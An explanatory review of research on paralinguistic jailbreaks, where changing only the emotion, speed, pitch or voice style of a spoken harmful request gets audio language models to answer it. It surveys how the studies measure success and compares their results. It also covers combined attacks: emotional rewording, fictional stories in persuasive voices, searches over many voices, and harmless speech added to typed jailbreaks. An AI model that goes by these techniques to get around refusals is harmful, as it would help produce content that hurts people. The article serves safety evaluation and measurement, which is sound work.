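# Paralinguistic jailbreaks: how emotion, prosody and speaking style change what audio language models refuse

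## What a paralinguistic jailbreak is and how it is measured

Audio language models, which run voice assistants and the voice modes of chatbots, are language models that take sound as input. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as a request for instructions on making illegal drugs. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A paralinguistic jailbreak does this by changing only the delivery, meaning the emotion, pitch, loudness, speed or voice quality of the speech. For example, a model refuses a harmful request spoken in a neutral voice but answers the same words when the voice is angry, panicked or fast.

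A paralinguistic feature is a quality of how someone speaks that carries meaning beyond the words, such as an angry tone. Many of these features are part of prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech.

### How a model takes in speech

The two main kinds of voice system are cascaded and end-to-end. A cascaded system turns speech into text with a speech recogniser and passes the transcript to an ordinary language model. An end-to-end model works from the sound itself. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual end-to-end design. An audio encoder turns the waveform into a series of vectors, a projector converts these into the form the language model works with, and the language model generates text from them much as it would from typed words.

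A cascade loses most of the delivery when it transcribes speech. "Leave me alone" becomes the same three words whether the speaker sobbed or laughed, though the punctuation may differ. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) defines the "acoustic surplus" as I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), where A is the audio, T is the transcript, Y is the judgement the system has to make, and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The surplus is close to zero for sorting news stories by topic, because the words suffice, and larger for detecting sarcasm. Whether a request is harmful also depends mostly on its words, so delivery should rarely affect refusal. An end-to-end model has to learn this stability, while a cascade gets most of it from discarding the delivery.

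Cascades remain common, which *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on speaker-activated backdoors, attributes to their modular design and compatibility with existing text models. OpenAI instead trained GPT-4o as one network across text, images and sound, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). In July 2026 it introduced voice models that listen and respond continuously and can follow pauses and changes of pace. These are the new defaults for both paying and free users, according to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). OpenAI's pitch to developers in *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* is that each handoff in a pipeline of separate components can lose timing, context or conversational rhythm.

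A model labelled "end-to-end" can still behave much like a cascade, though. Billa compared each of several such models with a cascade built on the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost like its cascade, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.93 on news topics, where 1 is perfect. Qwen2-Audio, an open model that many jailbreak studies use, agreed less closely with its cascade, scoring 0.54 to 0.85 on tasks that need only the words.

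Koduru and colleagues examined the models' internal representations of the same sentences recorded in seven speaking styles. A simple classifier that read the later layers of the audio encoder identified the style 82–85% of the time, against 14.3% by chance. But when asked to describe the tone, three of the models were right only 20–54% of the time. Qwen2-Audio's descriptions depended almost entirely on the words, while those of the related Qwen2.5-Omni depended mostly on the sound. Even in Qwen2-Audio, the style could be identified from every layer of the language model, so speaking style could in principle affect a model's answer even if the model cannot name the tone.

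If a model learns to refuse mainly from typed examples, that training carries over to speech only to the extent that the model represents a spoken request similarly to the same request in text. This has to hold for every voice, and it probably does for calm synthetic speech but may not for a scream. OpenAI's early evidence was reassuring but limited. GPT-4o avoided unsafe output in 95% of text tests and 93% of the same tests in audio. However, OpenAI had made the audio with a speech synthesiser, and it acknowledged that such a test might miss differences in intonation and valence (how positive or negative a voice sounds) that could change the model's behaviour.

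### The definition and its neighbours

The direct way to look for a paralinguistic jailbreak is a matched-text test, which keeps the words the same and changes only the delivery. This takes some care, because a model may misrecognise a rushed or whispered request and answer a different one. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, dropped three of their 100 harmful requests because transcripts of the recordings differed too much from the script. They still list the remaining recognition differences as a possible confound.

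Paralinguistic jailbreaks differ from several other audio attacks that resemble them. The most familiar is rewording, in which an attacker may wrap a request in a story or bury it among harmless questions. A model that then answers has responded to different words, even if an actor reads them with feeling. Another is optimised noise, in which the attacker computes small changes to the waveform that push a particular model towards a harmful answer. Nobody could produce these changes by talking differently.

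Changes of speaker are harder to separate. Age, gender and accent are traits of the person, not of how they say a given sentence. *StyleBreak*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, calls speaker-specific traits extralinguistic and uses "paralinguistic" only for emotion. The distinction matters in practice because a model whose refusals change with accent treats groups of people unequally. Refusals that change when a speaker raises their voice don't single out a group in the same way, since anyone can do that.

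The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws the line differently, grouping emotion, accent, age and gender with some changes of language in one "acoustic layer". A success rate for that whole layer is therefore not a success rate for delivery alone. Speed is hard to classify under any scheme. The survey counts speaking rate as acoustic and a sped-up recording as signal processing, though in both cases the model receives the same words at a faster speed.

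### Counting refusals and counting harm

Studies report their results using several similar-sounding measures. The non-refusal rate is the share of harmful requests whose answer contains no standard refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry", so a short program can compute it. The unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests whose answer a judge, usually another language model, rates as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds by each study's own criterion, which may be either of the first two or something stricter.

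An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports it alongside the unsafe rate for unmodified requests. If a model answers 30% of harmful requests in both a calm voice and a panicked one, the panic has not raised the rate. It is also important to measure the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety score but be useless.

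Counting every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak overstates harm, because a model that rambles or repeats the question has not refused. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show this for text jailbreaks in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They translated harmful requests into languages for which models have little training data. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when success was measured by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when it was measured by a judge model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

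Weaker audio models are prone to giving replies that neither refuse a request nor answer it. In *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that SALMONN sometimes transcribed a recording, or speculated about the speaker's emotions, when it should have replied. Such replies may help explain a result that Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. With an angry voice, the smaller SALMONN had a non-refusal rate of 91.28% but an unsafe rate of only 22.31%. With a disgusted voice, the larger SALMONN had a non-refusal rate of 75.77% and a higher unsafe rate of 81.03%, which means that the judge found harm in some answers that contained a refusal phrase. This can happen when a model apologises and then complies.

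Judges make mistakes as well, and the mistakes do not cancel out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation. If α is the true success rate, then

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 4% of requests in every voice, and that the judge catches 90% of them. Suppose also that panicked speech makes the model ramble, and that the judge wrongly flags 10% of its harmless answers to a panicked voice but only 5% of those to a calm one. The measured rates come out at about 13% and 8%. A study would report an effect of panic where there was none. Checking the judge against human readers for each delivery separately would expose the error; one overall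 accuracy figure could hide it.

### One attempt or several

Many studies try each request more than once. Best-of-N scoring counts an attack as successful if any of N attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 4%, six attempts all fail with probability 0.96^6, or about 78%, so the attack succeeds about 22% of the time even if the voice never changes. A study that tried six voices, counted any success and compared the result with a single neutral attempt could therefore report a fivefold increase even if delivery had no effect.

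Real attempts are not independent, mainly because a model may answer one borderline request almost every time and refuse another almost every time. In the extreme case, it always answers the same 4% of requests and never the rest, so six attempts still yield 4%. For a model with a true average of 4%, six plain repeats should therefore yield at most 22% on average. If the model always picks the most probable next word (greedy decoding), an identical recording should produce an identical answer, so repeats add nothing.

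In Qian and Li's results for Qwen2-Audio, the neutral voice succeeded on 4 of 95 requests, and five other deliveries succeeded on between 28 and 38 each. If the six deliveries had succeeded independently of each other, at least one would have succeeded on about 88% of the requests. At least one actually succeeded on 44 of the 95, or 46%, so the deliveries were largely succeeding on the same requests.

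The 46% figure is probably higher than six neutral attempts would have given, since the observed neutral rate implies about 22%. But that rate is based on only four successes in 95, and its 95% confidence interval extends to 10.3%. At that rate, six independent attempts would have about a 48% chance of at least one success. Qian and Li warn that the pooled figure is not matched to a single neutral attempt. Their comparisons of one delivery with one neutral reading do not have this problem.

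The remedy is to test the neutral voice as many times as the altered ones. Work on text models shows that repetition alone can produce many successes. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2, an older open model, 50 times each at a very high randomness setting. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts, a higher rate than most of the elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier comparison, although many of the prompts were fairly mild. Nguyen and colleagues sent the same model 50 plainly harmful requests, 100 times each, at an ordinary randomness setting. Every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and half got at least one that the judge scored as a success, or about 42% by an informal hand reading. They recommend testing unmodified requests with the same number of attempts as the attack, and this advice applies equally to speech.

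### A benchmark that falls outside the definition

Chat-Audio Attacks, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in 2024, mostly tests changes to a few words or added noise rather than paralinguistic jailbreaks. It has 1,680 samples in 360 sets, and the researchers ran it on six models. For 120 emotion-labelled sentences from the television series *Friends*, the team also had a synthetic voice read the line in the opposite emotion, or laid music of the opposite mood under the original reading. Of these two changes, only the synthetic reading alters the delivery while keeping the words the same, because the music leaves the voice as it was.

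But the sentences are harmless. The team filtered out sensitive topics such as sex, drugs and religion, along with anything GPT-4 could not give a reasonable reply to, so there are no refusals that a change of voice could remove. The benchmark measures whether answers stay coherent. Feng and colleagues' 2026 survey nevertheless lists it among tests of whether acoustic changes alter safety behaviour. The benchmark's creators wrote that they could not test audio jailbreaks because almost no open-source work on them existed at the time.

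GPT-4o scored the coherence of the models' answers out of 5. It gave its own answers 4.45 without an attack, 4.35 with the opposite tone and 4.43 with the music. Qwen2-Audio's score fell from 3.46 without an attack to 2.71 with the opposite tone and 2.85 with the music. The choice of sentences may explain part of that fall, because each model has only one no-attack score, while the emotional clips use only the *Friends* lines. But five human raters saw a similar pattern, with Qwen2-Audio dropping from 3.82 to 2.88 across the two emotional conditions and GPT-4o from 4.33 to 4.12.

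GPT-4o's steadiness may not be a strength. Yang and colleagues argue that a model unaffected by a mismatched tone may simply be poor at recognising emotion, since people readily pick up sarcasm or a passive-aggressive edge. Their scoring could not distinguish robustness from poor emotion recognition, because the judge read transcripts and assessed whether the reply suited the words. By the same argument, a good defence against paralinguistic jailbreaks should not discard tone altogether. Doing so would stop the attacks, but the voice assistant would then answer a frightened caller exactly as it answers a bored one.

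## Same words, different delivery: emotion, intensity and intonation

Three studies have put the same harmful requests to audio language models in different voices and scored each recording on its own. Their results differ on how much delivery matters, and sometimes on whether it raises or lowers the rate of harmful answers. They differ most clearly for Qwen2-Audio, which all three studies tested. An angry voice made almost no difference in one study but raised the number of harmful answers almost ninefold in another.

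### Six emotions, ten models

Feng and colleagues (ICASSP 2026) ran the broadest test of emotion. They used a speech synthesiser to read the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, in a neutral voice and in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness). Each emotion was produced at low, medium and high intensity, for a total of 8,320 recordings. The synthesiser imitated clips from CREMA-D, a collection of emotional speech labelled by emotion and intensity, while keeping the speaker's characteristics fixed. At least three annotators checked every recording, and the team remade any emotional recording if the annotators did not all agree on its emotion and intensity.

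The emotion that produced the highest unsafe rate varied across the ten models. It was anger in Typhoon-audio and MiniCPM-o-2.6, sadness in Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, fear in DeSTA2.5-Audio, and disgust in the larger SALMONN and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Gemini 1.5 Flash, disgust tied with happiness. The neutral voice had the highest rate in SpeechGPT and the smaller SALMONN, whose unsafe rate fell from 34.2% in a neutral voice to 21.7% in a fearful one. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite error, refusing harmless requests that merely sound harmful, and found that emotion and speed also changed how often models refused, but the direction depended on the model.

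Another factor often had more influence than emotion. Typhoon-audio gave unsafe answers to 45.2% of the requests when they were typed, 64.0% when they were spoken in a neutral voice and 71.8% when they were spoken in an angry one, so switching from text to neutral speech raised the rate more than twice as much as adding anger did.

Emotion had its clearest effect on MiniCPM-o-2.6. The model gave harmful answers to 17 of the 520 requests when they were spoken in a neutral voice, 18 at low anger, 19 at medium anger and 88 at high anger. At least 71 requests got a harmful answer in the very angry voice but not in the neutral one. Feng and colleagues report no significance tests, but chance does not plausibly explain a gap this large. The gap may reflect fewer distinct requests, however, because AdvBench contains duplicates. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks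 on audio models, used a deduplicated version with only 50 requests.

For the safer models, the differences between emotions come from very few unsafe answers. Qwen2.5-Omni gave six unsafe answers to 1,560 recordings in its "worst" emotion, sadness, and one to 520 recordings in the neutral voice. Qwen2-Audio gave 8 unsafe answers to the neutral voice, or 1.5%, and the 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 3.0% covers its rates for all five emotions. The data do not clearly separate any emotion from the neutral voice. Feng and colleagues treat this model as unstable because its unsafe rate varies across emotions by nearly as much as its average, but that average is only 1.8%.

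### Is medium intensity the riskiest?

Feng and colleagues claim that medium emotional intensity often poses the greatest risk, and suggest that models may be more vulnerable to subtle, natural variation than to exaggerated emotion. For each model, they compared three intensity levels of the non-neutral emotion with the highest unsafe rate.

Medium intensity produced the most unsafe answers in five of the ten models, low intensity in two and high intensity in two. All three levels tied in Qwen2.5-Omni. If intensity made no difference and the models were independent, medium would still rank first in at least five of the nine untied models about 14% of the time. Some of the margins are also tiny, such as 7 unsafe answers for medium fear and 6 for low fear in DeSTA2.5-Audio.

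The largest differences go the other way. For the larger SALMONN, medium disgust was the safest level, with an unsafe rate of 72.3%, against 88.1% for low and 82.7% for high. For MiniCPM-o-2.6, nearly all of the effect came from high anger. Averaged over the ten models, the unsafe rate was about 22% at low intensity, 21% at medium and 23% at high. The results support the weaker claim that stronger emotion does not reliably produce more harmful answers.

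It is also unclear whether the models noticed the milder emotions at all. The annotators' agreement shows only that people could hear them. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, point out that Feng and colleagues did not test whether the models perceived the emotions. They gave harmless tasks, spoken in a neutral and a mildly frustrated voice, to eight models, most of them newer than those Feng and colleagues used. People classified the voice correctly in 65.3% of judgements. When the wording was neutral, the models labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips, although seven of the eight recognised strong acted anger at least 73% of the time. The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on task accuracy in seven of the eight models.

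MiniCPM-o-2.6's jump at high anger would make sense if the model detected anger only when it was strong. But Luo and colleagues did not test this model, and a model can also react to a sound that it cannot identify.

### Panic, anger, speed and whispering

Qian and Li found much larger effects on Qwen2-Audio. They tried each of 95 requests once in each of six deliveries. The model gave harmful answers to 4 requests in the neutral voice, the same number as for typed text. The count rose to 38 for panic, 35 for anger, 32 for fast speech, 29 for a commanding voice and 28 for a whisper. The increase does not seem specific to strong emotion, since a slow whisper produced about three-quarters as many harmful answers as panic.

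Of the six deliveries, commanding speech is the least controlled comparison. The researchers switched to a male voice because the synthetic female voice they used elsewhere could not reach a low enough pitch. The change of speaker, and not only the commanding manner, may have contributed to the 29 successes. Without this delivery, the number of requests on which at least one delivery succeeded falls from 44 to 40, so the main result does not depend on it.

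The researchers also put the emotion into the words, adding urgent, angry or authoritative phrasing to the requests and having a flat voice read them. This produced 11 harmful answers. They compare this with the 44 from emotional audio, a figure that pools six deliveries. Comparing it with single deliveries is fairer, and even the lowest of those counts, 28 for the whisper, is well above 11. Combining emotional wording with emotional audio produced 48, which was not significantly different from 44.

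The evidence from other models is weaker because Qian and Li report only pooled results for them. With GPT-4o, at least one of the six deliveries succeeded on 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%), while a single neutral reading succeeded on 2.1%. Six independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once on about 12% of requests without any change of voice. The same calculation, using the higher of the two rates reported for unaltered requests, gives about 19% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose pooled result was 21.2%, and 36% for SALMONN, whose pooled result was 39.8%. These estimates are upper limits, and real repeats would probably succeed less often. Delivery may well have affected all three models, but the pooled figures are not enough to establish by how much.

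A small test with human voices suggests that the Qwen2-Audio result is not limited to synthetic speech. Three people each recorded the same 20 requests. Coached panic succeeded in 25 of 60 recordings and a commanding manner in 19, close to the synthetic rates. But Qian and Li give no neutral count for these speakers, so readers cannot tell how much the panic raised the success rate. The 60 recordings also cover only 20 different requests.

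Qian and Li have not released their recordings or code because releasing them could make harmful attacks easier to reproduce. The precaution is reasonable, but it prevents other researchers from playing the same recordings to the model or rescoring its answers.

### Editing a recording

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, generated plain synthetic speech and then edited the recordings. Fourteen of their 20 edits change loudness, speed or pitch, or add laughter or a scream. The other six add background noise or imitate celebrities, which changes something other than delivery. The researchers also searched over combinations of edits, but the results here are for single edits, tried once each, on 2,497 explicitly harmful requests unless stated otherwise.

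The smaller SALMONN's attack success rate was 31.4% for the original recordings, and edits to the audio changed it strongly in both directions. Making the opening much louder raised it by 21.4 percentage points, and adding a scream raised it by 18.0. Intonation edits, which raised the pitch in steps through the recording, lowered it by 25 to 28 points. In the larger SALMONN, the same intonation edits changed the rate by between −1.0 and +11.7 points, so even two sizes of one model can respond differently.

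The increases may have little to do with emotion. Background machine noise, which conveys no anger, raised the smaller SALMONN's rate by 20.3 points, almost as much as the louder opening did. Many kinds of unfamiliar sound seem to disrupt this model. The decreases are ambiguous too, because an answer counted as a success only if it was over 50 words long and the judge found it harmful. A model that failed to understand an edited request would therefore look safer without having refused it.

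The delivery edits had little effect on Qwen2-Audio, and most made it safer. It gave harmful answers to 16.8% of the original requests. Thirteen of the 14 edits lowered that rate, by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points, while faster speech raised it by 1.1 points. A scream lowered it by 3.7 points, or about 92 fewer harmful answers, which is unlikely to be chance with this many requests.

GPT-4o-Audio was even more resistant. To limit the cost, Cheng and colleagues tested it on only 262 explicit requests and 237 less direct ones. Before any edits, it gave harmful answers to 0.7% and 0.8% of them, respectively. Background noise caused the largest increase in either rate, 1.7 points. The largest increase from a delivery edit was 1.5 points, or four more harmful answers.

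### The conflict over Qwen2-Audio

| Study | Requests | Speech | Judge | Neutral or unedited | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | Synthesiser imitating emotional clips | GPT-4o | 1.5% | Angry: 1.2% |
| Qian and Li | 95 from AdvBench and HarmBench | Commercial synthesiser with set deliveries | Two of three automatic judges, plus a minimum length | 4.2% | Angry: 36.8% |
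| Cheng and colleagues | 2,497 explicit requests from four collections | Plain synthetic speech, then edited | Llama Guard 3, plus a minimum length | 16.8% | With a scream: 13.1% |

Part of the conflict may come from the studies' labels. Cheng and colleagues used a second speech generator to add screams to their recordings, and a request with a scream in it differs from one in an angry voice. But the studies also disagree about speed, where labels are not a problem. When Qian and Li made the delivery about one and a half times as fast as their neutral version, harmful answers rose from 4% to 34%. Cheng and colleagues sped up their recordings by about the same factor, and the rate went from 16.8% to 17.9%. One difference is that Qian and Li's synthesiser spoke faster, while Cheng and colleagues compressed existing speech.

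The choice of judge is unlikely to explain the gap between 1% and 37% for anger. In Feng and colleagues' test, only about 3% of Qwen2-Audio's answers to angry requests lacked a standard refusal phrase. To reach 37%, a different judge would have to find harm in about a third of all the answers despite their refusal phrases. Qian and Li's scoring does not look especially lenient either. With unaltered requests, they recorded success rates of 5–7% for SALMONN, while the other two studies found over 30% for its smaller version. Their judges could still have made more mistakes with panicked or angry speech than with neutral speech. The automatic verdicts agreed well with human readers' verdicts on 200 answers, but the researchers balanced that sample by type of harm, not by delivery.

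The requests differ more. AdvBench consists of blunt instructions that many safety studies use, and a model may refuse those more firmly than the HarmBench requests that Qian and Li mixed in. Qian and Li report results by topic but not by source. The pooled success rate ranged from 4 of 14 (29%) for hate speech to 10 of 15 for self-harm, so a few unusual topics cannot account for the whole effect. Having more borderline requests is not enough to produce the effect either. Qwen2-Audio answered far more of Cheng and colleagues' requests in their original form, yet changing the voice rarely made it answer more.

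Speech synthesis is a stronger candidate, because two synthesisers can produce very different sounds for "angry". The choice of synthesiser matters little when the delivery is neutral. Peng and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio on 246 requests with four synthesisers and with human speakers, and the attack success rate stayed between 6.9% and 7.7%. However, it doubled to 15.4% when they switched one synthesiser from its default voice to either a male or a female voice. Most of the other 11 models hardly changed. The choice of voice can therefore move Qwen2-Audio's success rate by about eight points, a quarter of the increase Qian and Li found for anger. Peng and colleagues did not test emotional speech, where synthesisers probably differ more.

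The text sent with a recording may also affect whether the model refuses. Feng and colleagues sent each recording with a typed instruction to respond to the speech, while Qian and Li describe an attacker who supplies only audio. A typed instruction might make the model treat the recording more like a harmful text request, which it has learned to refuse. Yang and colleagues found in *AOR-Bench* that system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, affect how often audio models refuse, but they did not test the instruction that Feng and colleagues used.

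The synthesised speech, the accompanying text and the mix of requests could each explain part of the gap, and they may interact. No study has isolated them. Feng and colleagues' recordings are public, so the simplest first step would be to play them to Qwen2-Audio with and without the typed instruction. If the angry recordings still produced harmful answers about 1% of the time, the next step would be to generate the same requests in neutral and angry voices with several synthesisers and score all the answers with one judge.

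## Delivery combined with rewording or repeated attempts

A matched-text test isolates the effect of delivery, but attackers can also reword the request or try many voices until one works. Studies that allow rewording or repeated attempts report the highest success rates, up to 100% on some models. How much delivery contributes to these rates depends on what else changed.

### Rewording, emotion, age and gender

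StyleBreak, an attack Li and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, changes both the words and the voice. GPT-4 rewrites the request in emotional language, and a speech synthesiser reads it with a chosen emotion, age and gender. A small neural network trained on 200 AdvBench requests predicts which combination to try on a new request.

The researchers first tested the voice changes with the original words on four open models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Ultravox and MERaLiON. Emotional voices raised the attack success rate by an average of 9.1 percentage points. That is well below the 33-point rise Qian and Li found for anger on Qwen2-Audio, but not negligible.

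Speaker traits had effects of a similar size. Elderly voices scored 13.3 points above child voices on average, and male voices 8.3 points above female ones. A test of delivery therefore has to keep the speaker the same, so that these differences aren't mistaken for effects of delivery.

Li and colleagues suggest that models are more vulnerable to lower-pitched voices. Cheng and colleagues edited the pitch of a single synthetic voice, and their results suggest the opposite. In eight of their nine models, explicit requests succeeded more often with the largest upward shift than with the largest downward shift. Only one of the four models in Li and colleagues' tests of age and gender, Qwen2-Audio, was also in Cheng and colleagues' pitch tests, and all four pitch shifts made it safer. Something other than pitch may therefore explain the difference between elderly and child voices.

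Li and colleagues tested what each part of StyleBreak contributes by adding the parts one at a time, using 50 new requests and up to three queries per request. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Plain speech | Rewording added | Voice style added | Learned selection added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.0% | 15.3% | 17.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 22.2% |
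| MERaLiON | 4.0% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 37.8% |
| Ultravox | 4.0% | 5.4% | 14.8% | 16.9% |

On Qwen2-Audio, the full attack gained 20.5 points: 5.3 from rewording, 1.9 from voice style and 13.3 from learned selection. With 50 requests, 1.9 points is about one request. But the selection network chooses the wording and the voice together, so some of its 13.3 points may also come from the voice. Voice style, which here includes age and gender, therefore accounts for between 1.9 and 15.2 points.

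Ultravox shows the opposite pattern, with voice style adding 9.4 of its 12.9 points and rewording only 1.4. This is surprising, because Ultravox behaved almost like a cascade in Billa's comparison. One possible reason is how the study counted successes. Li and colleagues note that StyleBreak tended to make Ultravox reply that it could help, without giving explicitly harmful content. When they counted policy violations instead, the full attack raised Ultravox's rate only from 6.0% to 10.3%. Averaged over the four models, the gain was about 12 points by that measure and 22 by the main one.

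Extra attempts probably explain little of StyleBreak's gain. Li and colleagues also repeated the plain spoken requests, a control that most studies of repeated attempts lack, and the success rate did not initially improve.

StyleBreak also tested the combinations learned on Qwen2-Audio on two commercial models, without retraining the network. Adding its method to four existing attacks on GPT-4o raised their success rates by 2.1 to 9.5 points. Wording and voice changed together, so these gains do not show the effect of delivery alone.

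### Fictional stories in persuasive voices

In *Now You Hear Me* (EACL 2026), Yu, Jin and colleagues hid harmful requests inside fictional stories and had a synthesiser read the stories in five persuasive styles, such as authoritative or warm. The paper is best known for a 98.26% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash. That figure comes from a different attack, AdvWave, in which a language model repeatedly rephrases the request, although the abstract presents it as a result of the narrative format.

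AdvWave already succeeded 89.61% of the time with standard speech, so delivery accounts for at most 8.65 points of the styled version's 98.26%. The styled version also had the advantage of keeping the highest-scoring style in each round. Across three models and three sets of requests, it beat standard speech in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-Omni on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, where the success rate fell from 80% to 73%.

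Yu and colleagues mainly compare the stories as typed text with the most successful of five spoken styles. On JailbreakBench, the success rate against GPT-4o Realtime rose from 40.00% for text to 66.67% for that style. The same stories succeeded 47.33% of the time in a neutral voice, so about 7 of the 27 points came from switching to speech and 19 from the style. The five styles averaged 60.1%, about 13 points above the neutral voice.

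The next table averages the results over all three sets of requests.

| Model | Typed story | Neutral voice | Average of five styles | Best style for each set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 42.5% | 48.1% | 55.1% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% | 80.3% |

The average style raised attack success by about 7 points over a neutral voice on GPT-4o, but added nothing on Gemini. Averaged across models, the average style added 7 points and the best style for each set added 11, although Yu and colleagues write that styled speech adds 10–20 points.

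Picking the best style after seeing the results inflates the gain, especially on small sets. MaliciousInstruct has 100 requests, and GPT-4o's rate in the neutral voice was 49%. The five styles scored between 46% and 55%, averaging 49.4%. If all five were equally effective and their errors independent, the highest would still score about 6 points above the average by chance, which is roughly the gain reported for the best style.

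The Qwen2.5-Omni results are harder to interpret. Attacks succeeded less often with the best spoken style than with typed stories on all three sets. On AdvBench, for example, the success rate fell from 98.85% to 84.64%. Only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped early, repeated itself or did both. Better safety training therefore does not explain the drop, and a change of voice could raise the success rate simply by helping the model finish its answer.

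The paper also gives two different neutral-voice results for this model on the AdvBench stories, 56.15% in one table and 80.3% in another. The authoritative style scored 79.48%, so it either raised the rate by 23 points or lowered it by about one, depending on which baseline is right. The second table's column for the authoritative style contains the rate for the best of the five styles instead of its own, which overstates the authoritative style's effect on all three models.

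Without the stories, an urgent voice raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench requests only slightly, from 1.0% to 1.6% for GPT-4o and from 4.3% to 5.6% for Gemini. That is about two and four extra successes among the 300 requests that Yu and colleagues list for this set. Delivery may matter more once the wording has weakened a refusal, but the same change in odds also produces a larger change in percentage points near 50% than near 1%. GPT-4o's odds rose about 1.6-fold without the stories and 1.7-fold with them, although the first figure is based on only about three successes versus five.

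Two small checks suggest that the effect is not specific to one synthesiser. When people read 20 of the stories aloud, an authoritative delivery produced two more successes than plain reading on each of GPT-4o and Gemini. With a second synthesiser and 50 stories, it produced five more successes on GPT-4o and one more on Gemini. All four differences favour the authoritative voice, but they are too small to estimate its effect reliably.

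### Trying many voices

In their May 2026 survey, Feng and colleagues also compared attacks on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. One attempt in a neutral voice succeeded 7.1% of the time on average. With the best of 20 voices, the rate was 45.8%, the highest of any attack they tested.

Most of those voices also spoke a language other than English. Each request had one neutral English recording and 19 others that varied randomly in language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English, and 100 of those were the neutral ones. Each request therefore had, on average, fewer than two altered recordings in English, so the 45.8% is weak evidence of what happens when someone repeats the same English words in different tones.

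Feng and colleagues did not make 20 attempts with the neutral voice. Because they used greedy decoding, replaying one neutral recording would have produced the same answer each time. A fairer control would synthesise the neutral request 20 times, since small differences between recordings might be enough to change the answer.

Another of their attacks comes close to this control. It applied 19 random sets of audio edits, such as added noise, echo or changes of pitch and tempo, to the neutral English recording. Taking the best result from the 20 versions, including the original, gave a success rate of 22.3%. Trying many versions tripled the success rate even without new languages or speakers.

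For some models, however, extra recordings alone were not enough. Qwen3-Omni answered none of the harmful requests in a neutral voice and only 1% with the best of 20 edited recordings, but 24% with the best of 20 voices. For Fun-Audio-Chat, the rates were 0%, 3% and 44%. Changes in language, accent, speaker or delivery must have mattered for these two models, though the experiment does not separate their effects. For Audio Flamingo 3, the edited recordings succeeded more often than the voices, on 62% of requests compared with 55%.

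Rewording each request as a fictional role-play and reading it once in the neutral voice succeeded 37.6% of the time. This took about 12 seconds per request, including preparation, compared with 75 seconds for the 20 voices.

Cheng and colleagues ran a similar search on 262 requests. They made 32 versions of each recording by combining changes in emphasis and speed with background noise and either an emotional sound or a celebrity imitation. They counted an attack as successful if any version worked. The success rate rose from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio (from 2 requests to 22), from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio, and from 31.6% to 85.1% for the smaller SALMONN.

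Cheng and colleagues tried each original recording only once. If the 2 successes in 262 reflect GPT-4o-Audio's true rate, 32 independent attempts would succeed at least once on up to 22% of requests, well above the observed 8.4%. The search therefore does not show that the edits made GPT-4o-Audio more likely to answer.

A pooled rate can be misleading, as the Qwen2-Audio results show. Most single edits made this model slightly safer, yet the search more than tripled the attack success rate. Some combinations may be more effective than any single edit, but a search can also find more successes when every version is slightly less likely to work than the original, as long as different versions succeed on different requests.

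### Harmless speech with a typed jailbreak

Repeated attempts also complicate an attack that uses harmless speech. In *Acoustic Interference*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) typed a jailbreak prompt and, if it failed, sent it again with a harmless sentence spoken in an unusual voice. They tried up to 30 such recordings. This tests whether vocal style can weaken a refusal on its own, although it is not a paralinguistic jailbreak of a spoken request.

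With the recordings, the success rate rose from 51% to 100% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 56.1% to 75.6% on GPT-4o-Audio. These rates exclude answers that the automatic judge did not score. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary synthetic speech instead, the rates were 85.2% and 71.1%, so most of the gain came from adding any speech, or from the extra attempts that came with it.

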